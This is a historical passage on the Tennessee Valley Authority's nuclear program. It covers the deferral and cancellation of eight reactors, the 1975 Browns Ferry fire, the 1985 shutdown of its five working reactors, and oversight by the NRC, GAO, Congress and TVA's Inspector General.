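Two planning rules slowed the effect of weak demand on construction. Under one, TVA planned its plants around the high forecast. By the end of 1981, it thought demand had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding that forecast. This rule protected the region from shortages but left TVA with too many plants in most of the likely outcomes. In December 1980 the low forecast implied a summer surplus equal to about six reactors by the early to mid-1990s, while the high forecast implied little or none.

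The other rule was to add a reserve of about 30 percent to TVA's demand forecasts. GAO's *Tennessee Valley Authority Can Improve Estimates and Should Reassess Reserve Requirements* (1979), sent to Freeman that March, questioned this figure. GAO calculated that the reserve equaled one-third to one-half of the capacity of all seven nuclear plants, and noted that forecasts for the 1980s had been falling since 1974. By 1995 TVA was planning on a reserve of 15 percent. At the 1981 summer peak of about 21,000 megawatts, the difference between a 30 percent and a 15 percent reserve is more than 3,000 megawatts, or the capacity of over two reactors.

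### From deferral to cancellation

TVA deferred reactors in four rounds before it cancelled any. Deferring a reactor meant suspending work on it while keeping open the option of finishing it.

| Date | Reactors | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | Hartsville B1 and B2, Phipps Bend 2, Yellow Creek 2 | Deferral |
| May 1980 | The same four | Further deferral |
| August 1981 | Phipps Bend 1 | Deferral |
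| March 1982 | Hartsville A1 and A2, Yellow Creek 1 | Deferral |
| August to October 1982 | Phipps Bend 1 and 2, Hartsville B1 and B2 | Cancellation |
| August 1984 | Hartsville A1 and A2, Yellow Creek 1 and 2 | Cancellation |

Other accounts give different dates, usually because they confuse a deferral with a cancellation. Some date the cancellation of Phipps Bend to August 1981, when the board deferred its first unit, and that of Yellow Creek to 1982. TVA (1982) told the NRC in a letter of October 26 that it had already decided to cancel Hartsville B and Phipps Bend and was preparing to give up their construction permits. Some accounts date the Hartsville B cancellation to March 1983, which probably refers to a later formal step.

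TVA had been considering cancellation since at least December 1980. Peach compared several options using TVA's figures, which GAO had not audited. If TVA kept deferring four reactors and then finished them, its customers would have to pay another $586 million a year by 1987. If it immediately cancelled the two at Phipps Bend and the two at Hartsville B, and deferred the two at Yellow Creek, they would have to pay another $287 million. TVA also considered finishing all the reactors and sending the surplus power to utilities that burned oil, in states from Florida to New York, but its own customers would have to pay the interest until the plants were ready.

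Peach advised TVA to defer four or perhaps six reactors and cancel none. He thought the savings from cancelling were small compared with TVA's total revenue, and TVA's projections showed them disappearing after about 1997. The board would also learn more about demand by waiting about four years. Deferral was sensible if the demand forecast was as likely to rise as to fall, but every recent revision had lowered it.

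In early 1982 TVA compared the cost to customers of finishing Yellow Creek 1 on schedule with the cost of deferring it, discounting future costs by 15 percent a year. Deferral was cheaper in all six combinations of three demand forecasts and two time periods, by between $30 million and $610 million. Even on the high forecast, demand would grow by 4,089 megawatts by 1990, less than the 5,184 megawatts that four other reactors due in the mid-1980s would supply.

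When TVA compared deferring Yellow Creek 1 and the two Hartsville A reactors with finishing them, it assumed that coal costs would rise by 9.4 percent a year. At 11.4 percent, finishing the three reactors would have been cheaper on both the high and the medium forecasts. TVA planned to decide by 1987 whether to resume work at Yellow Creek, but on August 29, 1984, it cancelled Yellow Creek and the rest of Hartsville.

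### What TVA left behind at the three sites

TVA spent about $2.7 billion at Hartsville, northeast of Nashville. It had completed 44 percent of unit A1 and 34 percent of A2, with both reactor vessels installed, and 17 percent of B1 and 7 percent of B2. In July 1984, TVA's staff recommended cancelling the A units because of weak demand and possible further cost increases. In 2002, TVA sold 550 of the site's 1,940 acres for an industrial park, for $1.7 million. A private prison opened at Hartsville in 2016, and crews demolished the one finished cooling tower in September 2025.

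At Phipps Bend, in Hawkins County in northeastern Tennessee, TVA had planned two reactors with a combined capacity of 2,600 megawatts. It had bought nearly 1,300 acres of farmland for them, mostly through compulsory purchase. When it stopped work, the first unit was 29 percent complete and the second 5 percent. TNGenWeb's *Phipps Bend Abandoned Nuclear Power Site*, a local history page, puts the investment at between $775 million and $1.5 billion. It quotes a TVA spokesman who said the project was stopped because demand fell when aluminum plants closed and because reactors became much more expensive. TVA auctioned the site in 1987, and it became an industrial park. A one-megawatt solar farm opened there in 2017.

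TVA abandoned Yellow Creek, near Iuka in northeastern Mississippi, with a reactor and turbine building partly built, again citing rising costs and low demand. NASA then chose the site for a solid rocket motor factory, which was about 80 percent built when Congress cut off funding in 1993.

The figures for individual sites are less reliable than GAO's total of almost $5 billion for all eight reactors. Some accounts put Phipps Bend at $2.6 billion, but adding Hartsville's $2.7 billion would exceed GAO's total before counting Yellow Creek. If the Hartsville figure and TNGenWeb's range for Phipps Bend are right, Yellow Creek cost between about $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion.

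### Ten years of write-offs

While TVA was building a reactor, it recorded the money it had spent as an asset. When it cancelled the reactor, it had to write that money off, which meant charging it as an expense. Charging almost $5 billion in a single year would have required an enormous rate increase, since TVA's power revenue was only $5.4 billion even in 1994. TVA therefore spread the cost over ten years and recovered it through its rates.

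This came to nearly $500 million a year. Spread evenly over the 113 billion kilowatt-hours that TVA expected to supply in 1982, it was a little under half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $60 a year for an average household. Interest on the money TVA had borrowed was additional, and the bondholders lost nothing.

Customers of private utilities could bear such costs too. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) found that state commissions had usually put most of the cost of cancelled reactors on customers and taxpayers. But a private utility could deduct its loss from its taxable income, which passed part of the cost to the federal government. TVA paid no federal taxes, so it could not do this.

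### Why it took until 1982

In one sense, TVA corrected itself. A President appointed new directors, they adopted better forecasts, and the board stopped plants that the region did not need. No regulator, court or act of Congress made it do so. In a later interview, *TVA is no longer just another utility*, Freeman called the eight cancellations the board's most difficult decisions and said that poor load forecasts and the need to educate the public had delayed them.

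The dates support only part of this account. Forecasts had been falling since 1974, but TVA first deferred a reactor in 1979 and first cancelled one in 1982, five years after Carter began to change the board. The new directors also let construction grow during that time. Many years later, at 86, Freeman told a TVA board meeting that there was "an influence on you here that is not business-like" in favor of nuclear power, and that he had felt it himself as a director. He was by then an open critic of TVA's nuclear plans, but his remark is consistent with how slowly the board acted. Appointing a skeptical chairman may not be enough to rein in a program if everyone around him has spent ten years working on it.

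Other utilities began cancelling reactors before TVA did. The Energy Information Administration counted 100 cancelled reactors in the United States from 1972 to 1982, about 28 of them before 1977. The 100 reactors had cost about $10 billion, including $4.2 billion for six that belonged to publicly owned utilities. TVA's four cancellations of 1982 were probably among those six. The six averaged $700 million each, while the other 94 averaged about $62 million, mostly because their owners had stopped before spending much. Virginia Power, one of TVA's neighbors, cancelled four of its eight planned reactors and had to write off about $500 million. TVA's eight cancelled reactors averaged around $600 million each.

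This comparison stops in 1982, however. The study identified other reactors, at various stages of completion, that were vulnerable to cancellation and estimated that abandoning them could cost $4.5 billion to $8.1 billion.

State commissions rarely stopped private utilities directly. State authorities caused only six of the 100 cancellations by refusing to certify a plant. Shortage of capital mattered more. Private utilities blamed it entirely for five cancellations and partly for another 39. Their share prices were low, and selling more shares hurt existing owners, so managers had a strong reason to cut construction. Commissions influenced this indirectly, because a utility's ability to raise money depended on the rates its commission allowed. TVA's board could raise its own rates and borrow against them, so it could keep building for longer.

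An outside reviewer might not have told TVA to cancel sooner. GAO was independent and understood the forecasts, yet in December 1980 it recommended deferring reactors rather than cancelling them. Much of the local and political pressure was to continue building. More than 100 people, many of them protesters, crowded into the August 1981 meeting at which the board deferred Phipps Bend 1. About 40 wore yellow armbands to show that they were TVA's "hostages." Four days after the board deferred Yellow Creek 1 in March 1982, Senator John Stennis of Mississippi asked GAO to examine the decision, and GAO agreed with TVA.

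The delay was still costly. In 1977, when TVA was just starting work at Phipps Bend and Hartsville B and had not yet started at Yellow Creek, it needed $8 million in revenue that year to cover those six reactors. By 1980 it needed $116.5 million.

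## 1975–1985: Safety failures and the shutdown of all five working reactors

After the eight cancellations, TVA had nine reactors left. Five of them worked, three at Browns Ferry and two at Sequoyah, and by the end of August 1985 TVA had shut down all five. Weak demand had led to the cancellations, but TVA shut these reactors down because it could not show that they were safe to run. Its difficulties went back at least to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry.

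### The Browns Ferry fire

At noon on March 22, 1975, Browns Ferry 1 and 2 were running at full power, and TVA was still building the third unit. Cables from the operators' switches, gauges and alarms ran into the cable spreading room, directly below the control room, and fanned out from there to equipment across the plant. Some passed through a wall into the unit 1 reactor building. Workers had broken the seal around these cables to add more for a design change and were now resealing the hole, according to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975).

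Workers at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room than in the reactor building, so air flowing through a leak would bend the flame, but it could also pull the flame into the gap. The candle set fire to the temporary polyurethane seal, and the fire spread to the cables, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*.

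The fire started at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, operators noticed controls and instruments behaving strangely, especially those for emergency cooling. At 12:51 they scrammed unit 1, driving in the control rods to stop the chain reaction. But radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a scram, so the reactor still needs water. At 12:54 the operators lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. At 1:00 the main steam line valves closed automatically, according to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*. That kept steam from reaching the condenser, which normally turned it back into water, and from driving the reactor's usual feed pumps.

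The fire burned for more than six hours. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems at unit 1 and most of those at unit 2, as Lochbaum wrote in *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* (2015) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry.

Operators cooled unit 1 with equipment meant for other jobs. The pumps that supply the control rod drives could inject a small amount of water at high pressure. For a time, they were the reactor's only source of water, according to an operator quoted by CCNR, a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power. Operators also opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for a condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary water supply, to deliver much more water, as Touran explains in *The Browns Ferry Fire* (2022). Neither reactor's fuel melted. But the fire substantially damaged the wiring, and TVA removed the fuel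 from both reactors, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Operation of Browns Ferry, Units 1 and 2*.

A nuclear plant has several cooling systems so that if one fails, another can take over. This works only if a single accident cannot disable them all. At Browns Ferry, the fire reached cables for both the safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum calls this a common cause defeating multiple barriers in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016).

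The AEC had adopted a general fire rule in February 1971. It required owners to minimize the likelihood and effects of fires and to use noncombustible materials "wherever practical." The plant's use of a polyurethane seal is hard to reconcile with that requirement. A review group appointed by the NRC was fairly forgiving. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), Collins, Levine and colleagues noted that the AEC had reviewed the plant for its operating license in 1970–72, and that many things seemed evident after the fire that had not been evident then. This reasoning defends the cable layout better than it defends the use of a candle.

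The NRC issued new fire protection guidelines in May 1976 and a version for older plants in February 1977. It published binding rules in November 1980 that took effect in February 1981, almost six years after the fire. Among other things, owners had to protect at least one set of the equipment needed to shut a reactor down safely. The rules applied to private utilities as well as TVA, so the fire changed practice throughout the industry.

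### Low ratings and new reactors

Browns Ferry 3 entered commercial service in 1977. GAO reported in 1995 that between 1980 and 1984 the reactor received the NRC's lowest ratings for quality assurance and plant operations. The NRC based these ratings on regular reviews of each plant's performance. A low rating could lead to more inspections, but it did not by itself require the owner to shut down the reactor.

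In the same period the NRC allowed TVA to start two more reactors, Sequoyah 1 and Sequoyah 2, which entered commercial operation in 1981 and 1982. Sequoyah depended on the same corporate management as Browns Ferry, and that management was part of what the NRC challenged in 1985. The Sequoyah reactors were of a different design, however, and poor work at Browns Ferry did not prove that they were unsafe.

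By the spring of 1984, TVA had a plan to improve Browns Ferry's compliance with regulations. TVA's own safety reviewers assessed the plan in April and again in July. Between these assessments, they also reported on a valve failure in unit 1's system for removing leftover heat and on failures in the plant's high-pressure emergency cooling.

### The Nuclear Safety Review Staff

TVA created its Nuclear Safety Review Staff after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 to give the board independent advice on nuclear safety. The staff reported to the general manager and the board, not to the managers who built and ran the reactors.

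In September 1985 Willis (1985), TVA's general manager, sent the NRC a list of about 150 reports that the staff had issued since October 1979. The reports covered fire protection, operator training, missing calculations for pipe supports at Watts Bar, and a complaint of undue pressure on quality inspectors at Bellefonte.

The staff could investigate and make recommendations, but it could not stop work or shut down a reactor. It sent its findings to the managers concerned, who had 30 to 45 days to respond. If they disagreed with its recommendations, the dispute could go to the general manager and the board. A reviewer who disagreed with the staff's leaders could write a minority report or ask for a panel of three outside experts.

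For most of its existence, the staff issued its final reports before managers responded. By 1985 it was sending managers a draft first and working out their response with them, so that it could issue the report and the response at about the same time. This saved time, but it also let managers dispute criticisms before the report was final.

In August 1985, the staff's open findings still included some from a 1979 report on disconnecting wires to make testing easier and a 1980 report on operator training at Sequoyah. The staff generally kept a finding open until it had verified the correction, so managers had not necessarily ignored these, but nearly six years was a long time to settle how workers should test equipment.

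The NRC was also slow to learn of the staff's findings. Representative John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, wrote to the NRC's chairman in March 1986 that the staff's reports since 1979 had detailed many problems that reached the commissioners only in 1985. The NRC did not ask Willis for a full list until August 21, 1985.

### More than 5,000 concerns at Watts Bar

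In 1985 TVA certified to the NRC that Watts Bar 1, under construction since 1973, qualified for an operating license. The NRC withheld the license because of unresolved safety concerns. GAO reported that it had received more than 5,000 concerns from employees about construction defects and management practices.

That spring TVA had set up a program to collect such concerns. The Nuclear Safety Review Staff was in charge, but TVA hired an outside firm, Quality Technology, to conduct the interviews. The firm was to interview about 5,000 employees at Watts Bar and in the engineering offices assigned to the plant, according to the NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985). It also ran a telephone hotline. The 5,000 interviews are separate from GAO's count of 5,000 concerns, since one employee could raise several concerns or none.

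Quality Technology kept the employees' names in files that TVA could not see, and it removed identifying details from its reports. The NRC warned its inspectors that a report edited this way might misrepresent the concern or hide its connection to the rest of the plant. If only two people had worked on a pipe, for example, naming the pipe might reveal who had complained, but leaving it out would make the defect harder to find.

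The firm or the safety staff investigated concerns that might involve safety. The managers responsible for the work then proposed corrections, and both the firm and the staff could ask for changes. Complaints of harassment, including those from employees who said a supervisor had punished them for reporting a defect, went instead to TVA's own lawyers.

NRC inspectors examined the program over four days in July 1985 and found its procedures and independence generally adequate. In November the NRC called for at least two more inspections. It wanted its inspectors to review about 20 percent of the final reports on potentially safety-related concerns and about 5 percent of the others.

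By June, the safety staff had its own procedure for estimating how concerns that nobody had yet checked might affect Watts Bar's start-up schedule, according to an index from the NRC (2024). This was sensible planning for a plant that cost so much to delay, but it meant that the people overseeing the investigations were also thinking about the start-up date.

Employees had reason to be careful about what they reported. Dingell wrote of TVA's "history of harassing its employees" and said distrust of management had led TVA to hire Quality Technology. He asked whether anyone still in management had shared responsibility for past harassment. In 1982 and 1983, the Nuclear Safety Review Staff had investigated complaints that TVA had improperly ended the services of contract workers.

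Employees complained when TVA planned to move quality audits from a central office to the individual plants. Croes investigated for the staff and, in *Decentralizing the Quality Audit Program* (1986), found no apparent attempt to intimidate the auditors or weaken their work. He saw the plan as another reorganization, which would have been the third major one in five years. TVA had created a central Office of Quality Assurance in 1982 and dissolved it on September 13, 1985. It put the decentralization plan on hold in December after the NRC raised questions, and by February 1986 it was centralizing again. The changes may have been innocent, but auditors can hardly follow up old defects reliably when their own organization keeps changing.

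In 1985 TVA told the NRC that Watts Bar was ready for a license. But that December, representatives of TVA's own safety staff told visiting NRC Commissioner James Asselstine that construction at the plant did not meet federal quality assurance rules, according to later NRC testimony. The next month the NRC asked TVA for its official position, according to a TVA letter.

A few weeks later TVA reduced the staff's independence. In January 1986 it brought in Steven White, a retired admiral, to run its nuclear program and placed the staff under him. The staff moved from Knoxville to Chattanooga, where White's office was, and became the Nuclear Manager's Review Group. GAO's *TVA Nuclear Power* (1986), published that October, found that White was to approve the subjects the group reviewed and that the group would make recommendations when he requested them. According to Dingell, White also nearly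 eliminated Quality Technology's part in the concerns program.

The board argued that the new arrangement would give the reviewers a direct way to "force" corrections. This was reasonable, since managers had left some of the staff's recommendations unresolved for years. But the reviewers now worked for the person whose program they were reviewing. Dingell pointed out that White was under pressure to restart the reactors quickly, and that the board no longer had independent advice on whether that pressure was compromising safety. GAO found the group's responsibilities largely unchanged but said it was too early to judge its independence.

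### The shutdown of 1985

TVA shut down Browns Ferry first. Unit 1 had stopped by June 1985, judging by a later report in Nuclear Engineering International. GAO wrote that unit 3 was shut down after repeated safety and regulatory concerns.

Sequoyah shut down in August over a more specific issue, the federal rules requiring TVA to show that important electrical equipment would still work in accident conditions such as heat, steam and radiation. A motor that runs well in normal conditions may fail in hot steam, so the owner needs tests or analysis to prove that it will work, and records to show that the proof applies to the equipment actually installed.

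TVA had hired a consultant, WESTEC Services, to check whether it had this proof for Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. Before finishing its review, WESTEC found problems with Sequoyah's program. TVA began shutting down Sequoyah 2 on August 21 and Sequoyah 1 the next day. TVA's nuclear manager, Parris (1985), told the NRC that both would stay shut down until TVA verified that they complied with the rules.

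This meant that TVA could no longer vouch for the equipment, not that it had found equipment certain to fail. In letters sent on July 9 and July 24, TVA had identified components to the NRC as qualified, and Parris now promised to tell the NRC if any of them proved not to be.

After the shutdown, coal and hydroelectric plants supplied all of TVA's power in 1986 and 1987, up from 75 percent in 1982 and 1983. TVA had neglected these plants, and by the mid-1980s their performance had severely deteriorated. GAO found that TVA had cut capital spending on its coal plants from $522 million in 1980 to $118 million in 1987, in 1994 dollars, because it expected new reactors to come into service.

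### Who decided

TVA has presented the shutdown as its own choice. Its *Nuclear Energy* (2012) says that TVA "voluntarily" took all its nuclear units out of service for safety upgrades and other improvements. Parris likewise wrote in 1985 that TVA itself believed the problems at Sequoyah warranted a shutdown. GAO's fact sheet *TVA Nuclear Power* (January 1986) also refers to TVA's "decision to temporarily shut down" its reactors.

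The dates of the letters and other events of that year show how closely the NRC was involved.

| 1985 | TVA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| July | Identifies components at Sequoyah as qualified (July 9 and 24) | Inspects the Watts Bar concerns program (July 15–18) |
| August | Begins shutting Sequoyah 2 (August 21) and Sequoyah 1 (August 22) | Asks for all the Nuclear Safety Review Staff's reports (August 21) |
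| September | Dissolves its Office of Quality Assurance (September 13) | Demands answers about TVA's nuclear program (September 17); asks for investigations of employee concerns (September 26) |
| November and December | Submits a plan to improve its nuclear program (November 1); says it will reconsider decentralizing quality assurance (December 23) | Questions the decentralization |

William Dircks, the NRC's top staff official, sent the most important of these letters to TVA's chairman, Charles Dean, on September 17. He sent it under a rule that lets the NRC require a reactor owner to answer questions in writing, under oath, so that the agency can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a license. Problems at the corporate level prompted the letter, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on Tennessee Valley Authority*.

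All five reactors were shut by then, so the letter did not cause the shutdown. TVA appears to have made the immediate decision at each plant, but it had much less choice than the word "voluntarily" suggests. Once it doubted that Sequoyah met a federal safety rule, it could hardly have kept the reactors running while it waited for the NRC to respond. If it had tried, the NRC could have ordered it to shut them down.

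TVA had even less choice about how long the reactors stayed shut, although they kept their operating licenses throughout. It agreed not to restart any Browns Ferry unit without the NRC's approval, as Dalton reported in *NRC Gives Go-Ahead For Browns Ferry-1 Restart* (2007). The NRC also would not accept a restart at Sequoyah until it had reviewed whether TVA had resolved the concerns behind the September letter.

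At Watts Bar, the NRC could refuse to issue a license. According to an index of NRC exhibits, in April 1986 TVA withdrew two letters it had sent in February and April 1985 and confirmed that it was not then seeking a license for unit 1. The letters had probably said the plant was ready.

### A veto over safety but not over spending

The NRC could stop TVA's reactors but was slow to do so. The shutdown came ten years after the fire and about five years after the NRC began giving Browns Ferry 3 its lowest ratings. The NRC was slow partly because it depended on TVA for information, including the safety staff's critical reports.

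Dingell thought that TVA's lack of shareholders made this worse. At an ordinary utility, he wrote, executives, directors and even stockholders might question the nuclear manager, because an accident could destroy their investment. This is a plausible advantage of private ownership but not a dependable one, since the private companies that owned Three Mile Island had shareholders with the same interest, and the accident there still happened.

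Despite its delays, the NRC could require evidence before allowing a reactor to restart. TVA had to answer the NRC's questions, correct the problems the agency found and wait for its approval, even while the reactors earned nothing. TVA's borrowing power had protected it from other outsiders, but was of little use here because paying for repairs did not guarantee approval to restart.

Nobody outside TVA had similar power over its spending. The NRC could keep Browns Ferry 1 shut for unsafe equipment, but it could not decide whether the reactor was worth repairing. It also could not stop work on Watts Bar on the grounds that the plant had become too expensive, or make TVA repair its coal plants first. Congress held hearings and TVA got an Inspector General, but neither could veto TVA's budget. While the five reactors were shut, TVA still owed interest on the money it had borrowed to build them,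 and its board decided how much more to spend to restart them.

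## 1978–1988: What Congress, the GAO and the new Inspector General did

For several years before the 1985 shutdown, Congress had been asking how to supervise TVA. Senator Jim Sasser of Tennessee held a hearing on the power program in December 1980 and opened by acknowledging that Congress had limited jurisdiction (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Power Program of the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1980)). His subcommittee reviewed TVA's appropriations every year, but the power program had not received any for 25 years. The witnesses included Peach and Charles Dean, who ran Knoxville's city utility and later became TVA's chairman.

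Another Senate committee, Environment and Public Works, held a hearing in March 1981 and sent TVA five recommendations. It asked TVA to redo its demand forecasts, give the public more time and influence before rate increases, reconsider building its own plants, hire an outside firm to audit the whole corporation, and reorganize its coal buying. TVA was free to ignore all five. It began carrying out four but at first declined to carry out the fifth in full.

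### The powers Congress had kept

Sasser then asked GAO how Congress could improve its oversight of TVA. GAO replied in *Options for Oversight*, published in March 1982, that the law required Congress to act on the power program only when the Senate confirmed a director or when TVA needed a higher debt ceiling. The Senate had failed to approve only three nominees in 49 years, in 1951, 1975 and 1976. Neither house's committee report on the 1979 increase in the debt ceiling had mentioned the dispute over TVA's forecasts, although senators had heard serious questions about them.

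Congress could also hold hearings at any time, but it had held comprehensive ones on TVA only in 1938, 1948, 1958 and 1975. The first three led to changes in TVA's legal position. After the 1948 hearings, for example, Congress required TVA to get congressional approval for new power plants, a requirement it dropped in 1959. The President's budget office received the power program's budget every year, but it was short of staff and had not changed that budget since 1959.

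From the 1930s, GAO claimed the right to disallow TVA's spending, as it could at most federal agencies, but TVA disputed this. Both asked Congress to settle the dispute, and in 1941 Congress sided with TVA on the grounds that such control would hamper a business. After that, GAO could only advise TVA on whether its spending was proper.

Congress had recently treated another federal utility, the Bonneville Power Administration, differently from TVA. Bonneville sells electricity from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest. In December 1980 Congress let it acquire power from new sources, as TVA already could, but added outside checks. A council appointed by the region's governors would write a long-term plan, and Bonneville needed Congress's approval for any major new source that did not fit the plan. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had replaced the Federal Power Commission,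 had to approve Bonneville's rates, and customers could challenge them in court. Bonneville could evidently pay its own way and still operate under outside review.

Bonneville's example also shows that TVA's independence did not cause all of its troubles. The Northwest had built too many reactors as well, and its rates were rising for much the same reason. GAO warned Sasser that other utilities shared TVA's problems with rates and construction. It thought TVA's independence had more effect on how well outsiders could understand and influence the board's decisions.

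### The options of 1982 and TVA's replies

As agreed with Sasser's staff, GAO offered options without recommending any. Peach presented the options to Sasser's subcommittee that April. TVA replied the following January in a position paper, which GAO's *Triennial Assessment of the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1983) summarized.

Regular hearings were the mildest option, and TVA's own staff had suggested them. Congress usually called a hearing after a controversy and spent it on that one subject. A regular schedule would let members question major decisions before the board made them. TVA agreed that such hearings could be useful but questioned how often Congress needed them and preferred less formal contacts.

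TVA objected much more strongly to having FERC review its rates. It argued that the board was legally responsible for the power program's finances, and that nobody could fairly hold the board to account if another body set its prices. It also feared delays, with some reason, because FERC was two to three years behind in approving Bonneville's rates. Those rates took effect provisionally, and Bonneville would have to refund customers if FERC eventually rejected them.

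FERC review might also have changed little. FERC had always approved the rates Bonneville proposed, and the two disagreed about whether FERC could consider anything other than whether those rates covered costs. If it could consider only that, FERC would probably have approved TVA's rates too, even if they included the cost of an unnecessary reactor. Bonneville said its customers still valued having somewhere to appeal.

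GAO therefore suggested a weaker alternative. TVA would have to publish each proposed rate increase with its reasons, hold public hearings and explain in writing why it had rejected other proposals, but its board would still make the final decision. Consumer groups had complained that the board asked for comments after making up its mind. TVA called the proposed procedure costly and confusing. It had already begun announcing increases about four weeks before the board's decision instead of two, although a year earlier it had planned to allow up to six weeks.

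GAO had been asking for a long-range power plan since 1978, when its head sent Congress *Electric Energy Options Hold Great Promise for the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Staats 1978). The plan was to cover at least 25 years and go to the President and Congress. TVA said in 1980 that it was preparing one, but it had released nothing by March 1982. In its January 1983 paper, TVA said its power office had completed a plan and work on a broader one was under way.

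Some of TVA's customers proposed that a regional council like the one in the Northwest write the plan instead. Governors would appoint its members, who might judge demand more objectively than executives with an interest in building. TVA replied that the council would have influence without responsibility for the results. This is a fair objection to divided authority, but TVA's existing system had a similar weakness, since its directors did not pay for the surplus reactors they approved.

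### How the cancellations weakened the debt ceiling

Lowering the debt ceiling was the option that would most directly affect construction. Congress had set the ceiling at $30 billion in 1979 so that TVA could borrow enough to finish 14 reactors and add some further capacity. By April 1983, eight of the 14 had been cancelled or deferred, and TVA's staff roughly estimated that $20 billion would cover the remaining program.

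Congress had previously raised TVA's borrowing ceiling every four to seven years, but TVA would not need another increase until about 2000. The cancellations had saved customers money, but they had also postponed Congress's next required review by more than a decade. TVA could restart a deferred reactor without asking for more borrowing authority.

GAO told Congress that it would have to lower the ceiling if it wanted to keep reviewing TVA at the old intervals. TVA answered that Congress could demand a full account of TVA's plans at any time. That was true, but Congress could also ignore TVA indefinitely, whereas a lower ceiling would force it to make a decision. Congress did not act because it did not consider the matter a high priority, according to GAO's *Triennial Assessment of TVA, FY's 1980-1982* (1983), which followed up on the report's advice.

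Private lenders did not review TVA's plans either, because since the mid-1970s TVA had sold all its new bonds to the Federal Financing Bank, a part of the Treasury that lends to federal bodies. It did so mainly because the bank charged less interest than private investors. By September 1982 TVA owed the bank $12.3 billion of its $14.2 billion debt. GAO found that neither the bank nor the Treasury examined TVA's finances before lending, as long as TVA stayed under its debt ceiling.

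The bank also financed TVA's nuclear fuel. TVA had contracted for fuel for reactors it no longer planned to finish soon, and interest on the growing stockpile was pushing up its costs. In 1979 TVA arranged to sell the fuel and buy it back as needed, using a $2 billion line of credit from the bank. GAO's *TVA's Nuclear Fuel Sale And Leaseback Arrangement Needs Further Analysis*, published in March 1982, concluded that TVA had made the deal to postpone rate increases and had done so "without adequate analysis." GAO accepted that the deal was technically correct and resembled those of other utilities, but it wanted TVA to work out the full cost over 30 years and Congress to review any increase in the credit line. A year later TVA was looking for ways to stay under the $2 billion limit.

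### Congress after the shutdown

Congress had more questions after the 1985 shutdown. Dingell pressed the NRC about safety, while others asked what the shutdown would cost. LegiStorm, an index of government reports, lists GAO's January 1986 fact sheet as prepared for Senator Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire. According to GAO's summary, it covered the effect on customers of closing the reactors and slowing construction, the rate increases TVA expected over the next ten years, and TVA's steps to repay the Federal Financing Bank. Humphrey's questions were sensible, but he asked them after TVA had borrowed and spent the money.

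The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that relying on coal and hydroelectric plants would cost TVA $400,000 a day, or $146 million a year. This was presumably the extra cost of doing without the reactors, since TVA's power sales brought in billions of dollars a year.

By May 1988 TVA owed $17.9 billion, at least $8 billion of which it had not yet included in its rates (Ellis, 1988, *Experts take aim at TVA's problems*). The debt had risen by almost $4 billion since September 1982 and remained within the 1979 debt ceiling.

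Some critics wanted to change TVA's board, whose three full-time directors both ran the agency and judged how well it was run. In *TVA: A Path to Recovery* (1987), the Southern States Energy Board, through which southern states cooperate on energy policy, proposed a larger, part-time board. GAO reported that members of Congress made similar proposals, under which part-time directors would set policy and oversee TVA's managers. This would have separated oversight from management, but the President would still have chosen the directors, and they could still have set rates without outside approval. Congress adopted a nine-member part-time board in 2004.

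### An Inspector General appointed by the board

In 1981 Sasser had also asked GAO whether TVA needed an Inspector General, an official who audits and investigates a federal agency from within but is legally protected from interference by its managers. TVA's internal auditors had no such protection. They mostly checked financial controls, because the board thought they should stay out of broader questions, and they had no formal way to find out whether managers followed their advice.

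GAO's *TVA's Internal Audit Improved but Inspector General May Still Be Needed* (1982) recommended annual audit plans and a system for following up on findings. It advised Congress to watch TVA's progress for several months before deciding whether TVA needed an Inspector General. TVA made both changes within about a year and began auditing whether its programs were efficient. But its chief auditor still reported to an assistant general manager and had to coordinate his plans with a committee chaired by the general manager.

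A bill to create an Inspector General at TVA died in committee in the Congress that ended in 1982. A TVA director had opposed the idea at an appropriations hearing, saying that an Inspector General would destroy the "delicate balance" TVA had struck between independent auditors and managers who needed authority to do their jobs.

The board created the Office of the Inspector General (TVA OIG) in October 1985, according to the office. This was less than two months after Sequoyah shut down. The timing suggests that the nuclear crisis did more to change the board's mind than GAO's report three years earlier, though the report may have made the idea familiar.

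The board chose a career FBI official as its first Inspector General, and he started work in January 1986. It gave him a term of at least three years and access to all of TVA's records and meetings. He reported directly to the board and could issue any report he thought necessary. If the board removed him before his term ended, it had to explain why to Congress. By July 1988 he had a staff of 174, according to GAO's *Adequacy of TVA's Office of Inspector General* (1989).

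The Inspector General soon used this independence. One of his early investigations examined possible conflicts of interest in the board's negotiations with a nuclear adviser, and in October 1986 he criticized the directors and senior managers for how they had hired the adviser. The next month, after another investigation, he recommended suspending TVA's top operating official for 10 to 20 days over a breach of ethics. An auditor working under the general manager would have found it very hard to issue either report. GAO studied a sample of the office's audits and investigations and found no interference by the board.

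The office did much less to examine whether TVA was spending its money wisely. In the year to March 1988 it issued 43 audit reports, 38 of which covered financial controls, contracts and organizations that received TVA's help. Only four were performance audits, which assess whether a program is efficient or achieves its purpose, and GAO judged three of those inadequate. In one, the auditors had recommended controls that cost too much for the problem they had found. GAO found no such faults in four later performance audits. The directors of TVA's retirement system also refused to let the Inspector General audit it. He had the power to subpoena its records but did not use it.

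### From a board resolution to a presidential appointment

In 1988 Congress required 33 federal bodies, including TVA, to have an Inspector General. The powers of TVA's Inspector General changed little, because the board had already copied most of them from an earlier law. But the office no longer depended on a resolution that the directors could repeal. The directors still chose the Inspector General and could dismiss him if they gave Congress their reasons. The law set no term of office, and when the first Inspector General's three-year term ended in January 1989, the board let him continue without a new one.

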